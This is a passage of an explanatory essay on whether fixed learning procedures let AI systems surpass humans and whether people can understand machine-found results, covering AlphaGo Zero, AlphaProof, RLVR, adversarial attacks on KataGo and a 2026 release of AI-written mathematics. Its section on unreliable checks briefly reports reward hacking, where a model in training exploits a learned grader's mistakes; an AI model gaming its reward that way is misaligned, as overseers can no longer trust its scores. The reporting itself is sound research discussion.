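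During training the weights changed, and the games improved as the networks did. The step size also changed, on a schedule that people had set in advance, and the program adjusted its threshold for resigning hopeless games so that it would resign fewer than 5% of the games it could have won. So φ arguably wasn't completely fixed, but the rules for adjusting these settings stayed the same, and resigning early only saves computing time, so it is unlikely to explain the superhuman play.

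The one real meta-level change took place between the two runs. An automatic optimiser had tuned the search settings before the three-day run, and the team tuned them again for the 40-day run, using the network from the first run. The three-day run produced a program that won 100–0 without this second round of tuning. That run is a very clean case of a fixed learner beating human performance, although the evidence comes from games against other programs that had beaten people.

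### AlphaProof and the problem next door

Mathematical proofs can be checked as strictly as moves in Go. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a small trusted program at its core verifies every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that finds proofs in Lean with a loop modelled on the one for Go. Its network proposes the next step of a proof and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search tries the proposals, and Lean accepts or rejects each one. The system loses one point for every step, which favours short proofs.

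AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. The main loop needed far more problems than people had written out in Lean, so a language model translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal statements. Bad translations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove a statement that failed to capture the original problem. The network learned only from the attempts that Lean had verified.

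For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps learning after it has seen the question. A language model writes variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalisations and statements that might be useful along the way. It then writes variants of the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof trains on all of these together with the target. The easier variants provide the first successes, and what the network learns from them may bring the target within reach. The weights change a great deal for the sake of one problem, but the learning algorithm is the same as in the main training. (The engineers did choose some separate settings for this stage.)

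The table gives the share of problems AlphaProof solved in two sets it had not trained on. One set contains past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. The other comes from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

| Computing per problem | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
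| Search only, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search only, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The third row used 100 times as much computing as the second, so these figures don't separate the benefit of learning from that of the extra computing. But Hubert and colleagues say that training on variants often solved problems that extended search could not.

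At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took two to three days on each problem it solved, far longer than contestants get. AlphaProof is an example of the same mechanism working outside games, but it had not beaten the best human contestants.

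### Language models and answers that a program can check

Large language models (LLMs) now go through a simpler version of this loop, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. The model writes several answers to a problem. A checking program gives each one a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts θ to raise the average reward over all problems, mostly by making the rewarded answers more probable.

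A model can improve through selection, without any tree search. If it answers correctly once in 50 attempts, the attempts that pass the check are much better than its typical one, and training makes its typical attempt more like them. But if the model never produces a correct answer, every reward is 0 and there is nothing to learn from.

Researchers disagree about whether such training creates new ability or only draws out what the model could already do. The most discussed evidence for the second view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

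An invented example shows why the choice of k matters. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, but given 256 attempts it has a 99% chance of solving each one. Training then raises its success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers its rate on the second to zero. Pass@1 rises to 45% because the model is far more reliable on the first problem, but pass@256 falls to about 50% because it can no longer solve the second.

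Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On the Minerva benchmark, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems before RLVR than after it, given 128 attempts at each. The original models also assigned high probability to the solutions the trained models wrote. Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

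One reply is that a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right number by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and reports that RLVR then helps at every value of k. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read some of the solutions. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the original model solved, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. On a harder competition, the count was five out of six, after they set aside one unclear case. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain all of the original model's successes, but a handful of competition problems is weak evidence against them. The programming results from Yue and colleagues are harder to dismiss, since wrong code rarely passes a full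 set of tests.

A different reply is that new abilities can come from better use of old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR improves simple steps that a model can already carry out sometimes, and that the model can then link them into chains of reasoning that the original never produced. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete the solution 12% of the time, so a practically unsolvable problem becomes solvable without the model learning a new kind of step.

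Evidence for the other side also continues to appear. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of how training changes the inner workings of reasoning models, cites work by Morris and colleagues suggesting that RLVR mostly activates or rearranges abilities the model already has.

Some of this disagreement is about what "already present" means. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so they limited their tests to around a thousand attempts or fewer. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network also gave some tiny probability to every brilliant game it later played, and nobody would say those games were already present in it. By the same standard, an ability that a language model shows once in 200 attempts before RLVR was already present, and one that it shows once in a million probably was not. RLVR can strengthen existing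 abilities or add new ones, depending on the problems and on how long training runs. The largest model in the 2025 comparison was small by current standards, and Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the original.

Both answers are consistent with the claim that a fixed learning procedure is enough to beat humans. If RLVR only draws out ability the model already has, that ability came from the earlier training on text, which can also follow a fixed procedure. The dispute matters more for how far the process can go. AlphaGo Zero could keep improving from its own experience, whereas a model that can't get beyond the abilities it started with will need a better starting point.

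### Progress between generations

Scores in mathematics have risen fast from one AI system to the next. On miniF2F, a set of school competition problems, the best result Hubert and colleagues list from before the 2024 IMO is 43.4%. AlphaProof scored 99.6%, but on a corrected version of the set, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

The two systems behind this rise had different networks, training data and learning methods, so the rise doesn't prove how far a fixed learner can go. People also change all three between successive generations of language models, and AI systems do a growing part of that work. A higher score may come from more learning under the same procedure, from a better procedure, or from both, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

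AlphaGo's history shows how much a change of procedure can contribute. In DeepMind's own tournament, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 was rated 3,144, AlphaGo Lee 3,739, AlphaGo Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. To trace some of the gains, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs with the same loss function on the same stored games. A newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging two separate networks into one added around another 600. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, give most of the credit to "the algorithmic change". Two much earlier programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, had also learned by playing against themselves but never got beyond weak amateur level.

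A fixed procedure can therefore be enough, but only if it is a good one, and people took many years to find a good one for Go. Similarly, the fixed learner in Chandra and colleagues' experiment relied on a step size that an adaptive learner had found. AlphaGo Zero supports the claim about fixed learners because it went from random moves to beating AlphaGo Lee within 36 hours in a single run. The equivalent evidence for a language model would be a series of scores from one training run, with the procedure held constant throughout.

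### Where there is no reliable check

All these loops depend on a way to distinguish good results from bad ones. In Go the check is complete, because winning is all that matters and the rules determine who won. Lean checks every step of a proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Before the 2024 IMO, DeepMind's translation model produced a correct formal version of only 60% of a sample of olympiad problems on its first attempt. That was good enough for generating practice material, but in the contest a mistranslation could have led to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

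The usual check in RLVR is weaker still, because it covers only the final answer. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) points out that an olympiad solution can reach the right answer and still contain gaps or skip cases. It therefore adds a second stage of training in which another language model grades the whole proof. This is closer to what a mathematician would want, but it takes more compute, and the model in training can be rewarded for exploiting the grader's mistakes.

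Rewarding right answers doesn't guarantee useful reasoning either. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested, among other things, whether a second model could work out the answer from the written reasoning alone. On the tasks where reasoning did badly on such tests, training the model to answer without reasoning brought similar gains in accuracy, which suggests that the reasoning had contributed little to them.

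Outside mathematics and programming, there is often no program that can check the answer. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025), which proposes its own remedy, says that existing methods struggle in more complex and open-ended domains. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* says that fixed rules don't scale to complex tasks, and that replacing them with a learned judge invites reward hacking, where a system scores well in ways its designers never intended. No rule can determine whether a new law was wise or a business plan sound in the way the rules of Go determine who won. Waiting to see how things turn out gives very few results to learn from, whereas AlphaGo Zero had 4.9 million finished games to learn from in three days.

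### Superhuman programs that lose to odd strategies

Even with a perfect check, the loop can leave large gaps. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, and it learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat it. (The first author is Tony Wang, not Pei Wang, who designed NARS.) The program trained only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, with about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo itself.

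The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. Yet the opponent is a poor Go player that human amateurs can beat. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

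People can use the trick too. A Go expert on the team studied the game records and then, without help from a computer, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other players have since used the same idea against several other leading Go programs.

Results like these complicate the phrase "better than humans", because a player who beats a stronger player may still lose to a weaker one. The opponent beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the opponent loses to amateurs. The claim that AlphaGo Zero is superhuman rests on a similar chain, since it beat AlphaGo Master, which had beaten professionals. That chain is probably sound for ordinary play, because none of these programs was built to exploit another. It doesn't show how AlphaGo Zero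 would do against someone looking for its weaknesses.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with such rings, and newer versions learned to beat the original attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). When they trained the attacker further against a defended version, its success rate rose from 0% to 92% with a slight variation on the same trick. They also alternated between training the attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. A new attacker then beat the final defender in 81% of games, using less than 5% as much computation as the defender. A Go program they built around a different type of network was also vulnerable to the ring attack.

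Given that last result, the network's design is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have reason to explore the positions it misjudges. AlphaGo Zero's loop corrects a mistake only when an opponent exploits it, and an opponent with the same weakness won't do that. In KataGo's case, people found the weakness from outside the loop and changed the training to address it. Most human beginners can learn to defend against the ring once someone explains it, but the defended programs that Tseng and colleagues tested still lost to new versions of it.

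## Whether people can understand solutions they could not have found

AlphaGo Zero plays moves that its makers could not have found. The second of the three claims is that solutions like these can exceed human understanding. That depends on whether understanding a solution means predicting it, checking it, explaining it or reusing its idea. Prediction usually fails first, and it can fail even when the solution is ordinary.

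### Why a win is easier to predict than a move

In 1997 IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could have played at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't always have predicted its moves by their own judgement. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the AI safety reference site Arbital, gives the general rule that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The rule is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it, saying that no one could write such a story.

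The programmers could still predict that Deep Blue would try to win, and the stronger the program became, the surer they could be that it would succeed. Arbital uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for this state of mind, in which we become less confident about a clever agent's actions and more confident about their outcome.

A thought experiment in the same entry separates the two. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves you write down how likely you think each option is. You might give 60% to a rook move, 30% to a pawn move and 10% to an odd-looking knight retreat. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with the probabilities you wrote down. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue.

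Suppose the knight retreats. If Deep Blue made the move, your prospects have worsened, because its search rated the retreat above the rook move you preferred and probably found something you missed. If RandomBlue made it, your prospects have improved, because the lottery picked a move you had good reason to think was poor. This difference comes from your belief that Deep Blue selects moves that lead to wins, not from your list of probabilities.

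*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the principle into a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligent system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system. But a superintelligent system is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict it accurately. A reader commenting below Arbital's entry on the principle pointed out a gap in this type of reasoning. Someone could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and arrive at every move. This would take far too long to be useful, but the proof sets no time limit. The proof therefore rules out only prediction by a person's own judgement, and Arbital's entry allows for this with the qualification "without machine aid". Yampolskiy also accepts that people can predict better than chance.

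Unpredictable moves aren't always good. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a program may surprise people because it searches options they rarely consider, even though it is less competent than they are overall. The amateur-level program that beat KataGo fits this description. It also shows that confidence about the outcome can be misplaced, since KataGo lost nearly all of those games.

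### The air conditioner

People sometimes cannot recognise that a plan will work, even when they see it in advance. Someone in the eleventh century who was asked how to cool a house might suggest running cold river water over its surfaces, and they would understand that solution if someone else proposed it. But if they were shown a sketch of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to cool anything, because they would not know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure or that electricity can drive a compressor.

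Arbital calls an agent strongly cognitively uncontainable if it can win by using facts we don't know to form plans we wouldn't recognise as successful in advance. The eleventh-century householder can't predict the air conditioner or check its design before anyone builds it, but can easily check that it works once it has run for an hour and the room is cool. With some lessons on gases and electricity, the householder could probably learn to explain it too, and then perhaps work out how a refrigerator keeps milk fresh. The example shows that missing facts can stop people from judging a plan in advance, but it doesn't show that any solution is permanently beyond them.

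Yampolskiy quotes two arguments that an advanced AI would have such options and two that it would not. The first argument in favour is that some domains are rich and only partly known, such as human psychology, where people have repeatedly found surprising ways to influence one another. The second is that people in the tenth century had the same brains as people in the twentieth but could not have anticipated the later technology, so it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter.

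The arguments against start from what we know. Chemists understand their subject well enough to be confident that no chemical reagent will turn lead into gold, however clever the person or machine that mixes it. The apparent absence of aliens is also weak evidence. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel, for instance, it would be harder to explain why nobody has reached us.

Both sides can be right about different domains. The historical argument is strong in fields like medicine, where a drug could work through a mechanism that nobody has described. It is much weaker in Go or formal mathematics. The rules of Go are complete and public, so a strange move can't depend on an unknown law of nature. A proof in Lean likewise uses only rules of inference that its readers have already accepted. Readers may still lack the concepts they need to see why the proof works, even though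 they aren't missing any facts about the world.

### Whether anything must stay beyond people

The householder could have learned the missing facts, but philosophers and scientists disagree about whether there are solutions that people could not understand however long they studied.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be explained. A universal computer can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, and a person with a pencil and unlimited paper could do the same, so no machine can take a type of step that people could not follow. Deutsch says people also create explanations, and he calls people "universal explainers" because he sees no limit to what they could explain. If an explanation requires more memory or speed than an unaided brain has, people can use notes and computers.

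A person can follow every step of a solution without understanding it, though, just as running a copy of NARS would predict its behaviour without explaining it. Deutsch's claim about explanation needs separate support.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, looks for that support in the evidence about how minds learn. He calls a learner universal if it can improve itself without limit, and he sets out the case against such learners before arguing for them. Every animal we know to be intelligent reaches a limit, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work at it. The early AI programs meant to keep improving all stopped doing so. There is also a theoretical worry that a system learns quickly only if it starts with a strong bias towards some answers, and that this bias limits what it can learn.

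In one reply, Hall compares humans with their closest relatives. Humans and chimpanzees have almost the same genes, yet humans have spread across the planet by inventing clothing and shelter. Neanderthals had larger brains than ours, but their technology barely changed for 100,000 years. Hall thinks a general and unlimited ability to learn would explain the difference. He finds the scientific community the most compelling case. One scientist may be stuck with the wrong bias for life, but a community can try many and keep those that fit some part of reality. He sees no upper bound on what the community can learn.

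Hall concedes that individual people forget, age and take in information slowly. He allows that the average person may fall just short of universality, and that Newton or Einstein may have seen things that ordinary people could not have seen "no matter how long they took". He calculates that a human-level AI running a thousand times faster than a person could produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. People could understand all of it in principle, but one reader would need a lifetime to get through it. He worries less about missing facts, because finding them is what the scientific community does.

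Colin McGinn takes the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that theory. A monkey cannot form the concept of an electron, and more time or more facts wouldn't help. McGinn argues that people cannot understand the link between brain and consciousness for the same reason. We know consciousness by introspection and the brain by perception, and he thinks neither can give us a concept that connects the two.

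McGinn doesn't count a mind as closed to a problem merely because it is slow, forgetful or badly informed, so his argument doesn't apply to a solution that is only too long or that depends on facts we could learn. He also accepts that a matter closed to us need not be mysterious in itself, and that another type of mind could find it easy. His argument is about consciousness, so extending it to machine-made solutions requires a separate reason to think that those solutions depend on concepts people cannot form.

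The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Hall's appeal to science is subject to selection bias, because the history of science records what people managed to understand, and a subject closed to us would appear as an unsolved problem or not at all. But McGinn, in appealing to animals, ignores the possibility that language and writing took humans over a threshold. The fact that consciousness remains unexplained is also weak evidence for his view, since a problem that was only very hard could remain unexplained too. Even centuries of failure to explain a solution would not prove that it was closed to us. People can, however, measure how much time and help they need to understand a particular solution, and some solutions are far too long for anyone to read.

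### A proof that people can check but not survey

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered a prize for settling whether we can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that we cannot. Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

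They turned the problem into a logical formula. For the triple 3, 4, 5, the formula requires that at least one of the numbers is red and at least one is blue. Other triples add similar requirements. If 3 and 4 are both red, then 5 has to be blue. If 12 is also blue, then 13 has to be red, because 5, 12 and 13 form a triple too. A program called a SAT solver follows chains of deductions like this until it either finds a colouring or reaches a contradiction.

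The number of ways to colour 7,825 numbers has more than 2,300 digits, so the solver has to rule out huge sets of colourings at once. Heule and colleagues used one method to split the problem into cases and another to refute each case. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof was almost 200 terabytes long, but they compressed it into a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild it. At one character per byte, someone who read 25 characters a second without sleeping would need about 250,000 years to read the full proof.

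*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes an independent check by a program that had been formally proved correct. The program confirmed in 12 minutes that the million cases covered every possibility, and took 2,608 days of processor time to confirm that each case led to a contradiction. The result still depends on the logical formula correctly translating the original problem, but people can check this themselves because the rule that generates the formula is short.

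People can therefore be very confident that the proof is correct, and they can understand any single line of it, but they still can't say why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at some other number. They can reuse the method of splitting a problem into cases, but the proof gives them no new idea about Pythagorean triples. The only obstacle is length, so this is not closure in McGinn's sense. If the answer depends on an enormous number of small coincidences, there may be no deeper reason to find, and Deutsch could fairly reply that people have not failed to grasp an explanation if there isn't one.

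### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess is a better test of whether people can learn a machine's ideas, because experts can study the machine's moves and then try new positions. AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that were new to people and teach them to four of the world's best players.

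Researchers first looked for patterns in the numbers inside AlphaZero's network that went along with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if a second AI program could learn from examples of it and AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than human games did. They then turned each remaining pattern into a set of chess puzzles.

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles on each of three or four ideas. They then saw AlphaZero's moves for the same puzzles, with some of its calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. The study gives the scores as percentages without naming the players, and the counts below are calculated from those percentages.

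| Player | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four improved, and their combined total rose from 13 correct answers to 24 out of 52. In one puzzle, for example, the player wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where it provoked a pawn advance, and then retreated it to the natural one. This apparently pointless detour leaves Black's king weaker because the pawn has advanced, and in one line of play it lets White sacrifice the queen later. After seeing the calculations, the player called the bishop move "clever" and explained what it achieved. The player had solved none of the first four puzzles for this idea, but solved two of the four new ones.

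Another idea involved valuing space and active pieces above winning back a lost pawn. One player chose AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in a new puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player probably didn't learn the idea, and suggest that teaching it may take more examples.

The experiment is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for general learning. The study doesn't describe a control group, so practice or easier puzzles in the final round could account for some of the gain. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and players sometimes discussed that move in their comments and then chose another. Still, some of the best players alive mostly failed to predict these moves, and a short course of worked examples helped them explain some of the moves and find similar ones.

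### What a machine's result does for human performance

In a larger study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that Go professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have made instead. They rated a human move higher the closer its chance of winning was to that of the program's move.

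Professional Go players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves not seen in earlier games, and these new moves became associated with better play. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

These were real games with a lot at stake, which makes them a more realistic test than a short set of puzzles. But nobody assigned professionals to study with or without the programs, so other changes in training could have contributed. Players can also raise their scores by memorising the openings a program plays most often, without knowing why they work. The results are good evidence that people can use what the machines found, but weaker evidence that people can explain it.

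The AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a stricter test in 1988. A machine learner meets his highest standard if it can teach people what it has learned, and they then perform better than they could have by studying the same data on their own. The chess experiment had no comparison with people who studied on their own.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) applied this test in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. Their program learned relations between objects and expressed them as short logical rules. A rule of this type might be that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. Participants could not work out the target relation from the examples alone, but could apply it correctly once they had the program's rule. So some ideas are hard for people to discover but fairly easy for them to understand.

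In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the program could invent intermediate concepts to shorten its rules, but it gave them meaningless names, which affected how well people understood the rules. In the grandparent example, a reader will follow a rule about "parent" much more easily than the same rule about "p1".

A machine's explanation can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2021), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people simple two-player games using rules that a program had learned. Rules within certain limits of complexity helped people do better than those who learned alone, but rules outside those limits made them do worse. The experiments show that a program can pass Michie's test, but not how often programs would, because all these rules were tiny compared with a modern research proof.

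### FunSearch and solutions that people can read

A solution can be easier to understand if the machine is asked for a program that generates it. *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that takes this approach. A language model writes many versions of a short function, and an ordinary program runs and scores each one. The best versions go back into the prompt, and the language model tries to improve on them without any change to its weights.

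One of the problems resembles the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards make a set if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The largest collection that contains no set has 20 of the 81 cards. Mathematicians ask how large such a collection can be for any number of features. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

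A list of 512 cards would have been just as easy to check, but it would have given little hint of how to build the next one. The researchers learned more from the functions that FunSearch wrote. In a closely related problem, they read one of the functions and noticed an unexpected symmetry. When they restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry, they found better ones.

FunSearch also found rules for packing items into bins of limited size. The usual rule puts each item in the fullest bin that can hold it. Suppose an item of size 4 arrives when one bin has 5 units of space and another has 9. The usual rule uses the first bin and leaves a gap of 1, which may never be filled. FunSearch's rules tend to use the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight, so they would be more likely to use the second bin here. A person can apply this strategy after reading it once, for example when packing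 a van.

Writing a solution as a short program doesn't guarantee that people will understand why it works, because the program can contain numbers that work for no obvious reason. FunSearch also needs a problem on which a program can score every attempt. Still, FunSearch shows that people can restrict a search somewhat to get solutions they are more likely to understand. A model that writes long research papers would be a harder test of whether people can understand its solutions.

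### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that 63% of the 372 problems are fully solved and another 27% are solved in special cases. The release shows what it is like for experts to face many solutions they could not find, though the model is not a clear example of a fixed learner because the public doesn't know how OpenAI trained it.

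The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The new 199-page proof shows that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier results had excluded only a thin, narrowing region. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) that a human who did this would win an instant Fields Medal.

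It is not entirely clear how many results have passed a formal check. Leech and colleagues say that 42% come with a complete proof in Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* applies about the same figure to the "main results", which would be about 156 of the 372 families. But allAfrica's *Ai Smashes the Foundations of the Global Kingdom of Mathematics* gives a total of about 300, which is close to 42% of the manuscripts. Both counts could be right if several manuscripts share one formal proof. On either count, more than half of the release had no complete formal check in October.

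Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors within 24 hours. OpenAI revised another 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Errors can also spread between manuscripts. One 62-page manuscript claims to prove that no algorithm can decide for every equation of a certain type whether it has a solution in fractions, and it relies on two other unconfirmed results from the same release. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group of mathematicians advising OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the findings.

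A proof that passes in Lean can still leave doubt about whether its formal statement matches the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed this for the released proofs. Checking the statements is much less work than reading the proofs. The formal statement of the zeta result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition from Lean's main library, so there is little room for a mistranslation.

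Earlier, in September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as a paper with a Lean version. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who studied the paper would learn an argument that Lean hasn't checked, and would still have no explanation of the one it has.

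Explaining the October proofs has gone more slowly than checking them. *The Mathocalypse*, written the next day by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), reports that apparently almost none of them had yet been understood by any human. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which says roughly that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The release includes a proof of the conjecture with a Lean certificate. She found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, and she called one of its central constructions "some alien craziness". But when she asked OpenAI's Astra model what one component achieved, it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper. She also suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

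Her difficulties seem to come partly from the writing, which a clearer write-up would fix, and partly from the unfamiliar construction, which she might come to understand with study. The zeta proof may be easier to follow, since the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. None of this suggests that mathematicians cannot form the necessary concepts.

Mathematicians can also use a result that they cannot explain. One of the October proofs settles a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that it removed technical difficulties from his own work. According to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* report from late November, Kim still did not know whether anyone understood the proof. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of the same report, says that the proof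 had not yet passed verification. Kim can rely on the theorem if it is true, but he can't yet apply the proof's main idea to other problems.

According to the same report, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said in November that he had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself, and he published the proof in Lean. Vedomosti describes the proof as still under assessment, although some members of the Lean community had expressed full confidence in it. 72news.ru cites another newspaper's report that researchers had verified it. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, who is Kim's supervisor, called the claimed proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it builds on structures that people created. She also insisted that mathematicians need to know why a result is true as well as whether it is.

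These manuscripts don't yet provide a convincing example of the strong version of the second claim, that people cannot explain or reuse a solution even after long study. Experts had worked on them for less than two months when Kim spoke. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians took until about 2006 to work through it, even though a human had written it. The evidence would be much stronger if specialists still could not explain the Hodge proof after several years, with AI systems to help them.

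Some proofs are not available to study. In late October OpenAI said its model had settled part of another famous problem by proving that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

The difference between how fast AI finds results and how fast people understand them may matter more than any permanent limit on human understanding. According to OpenAI, each result took an average of about three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service. At that rate, the model would take about 46 days to work through the 372 families one after another, not counting time spent on problems it failed to solve. If one specialist needed six months to understand each family, understanding them all would take 186 years of work.

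## Learning procedures found by machines, and whether people can read them

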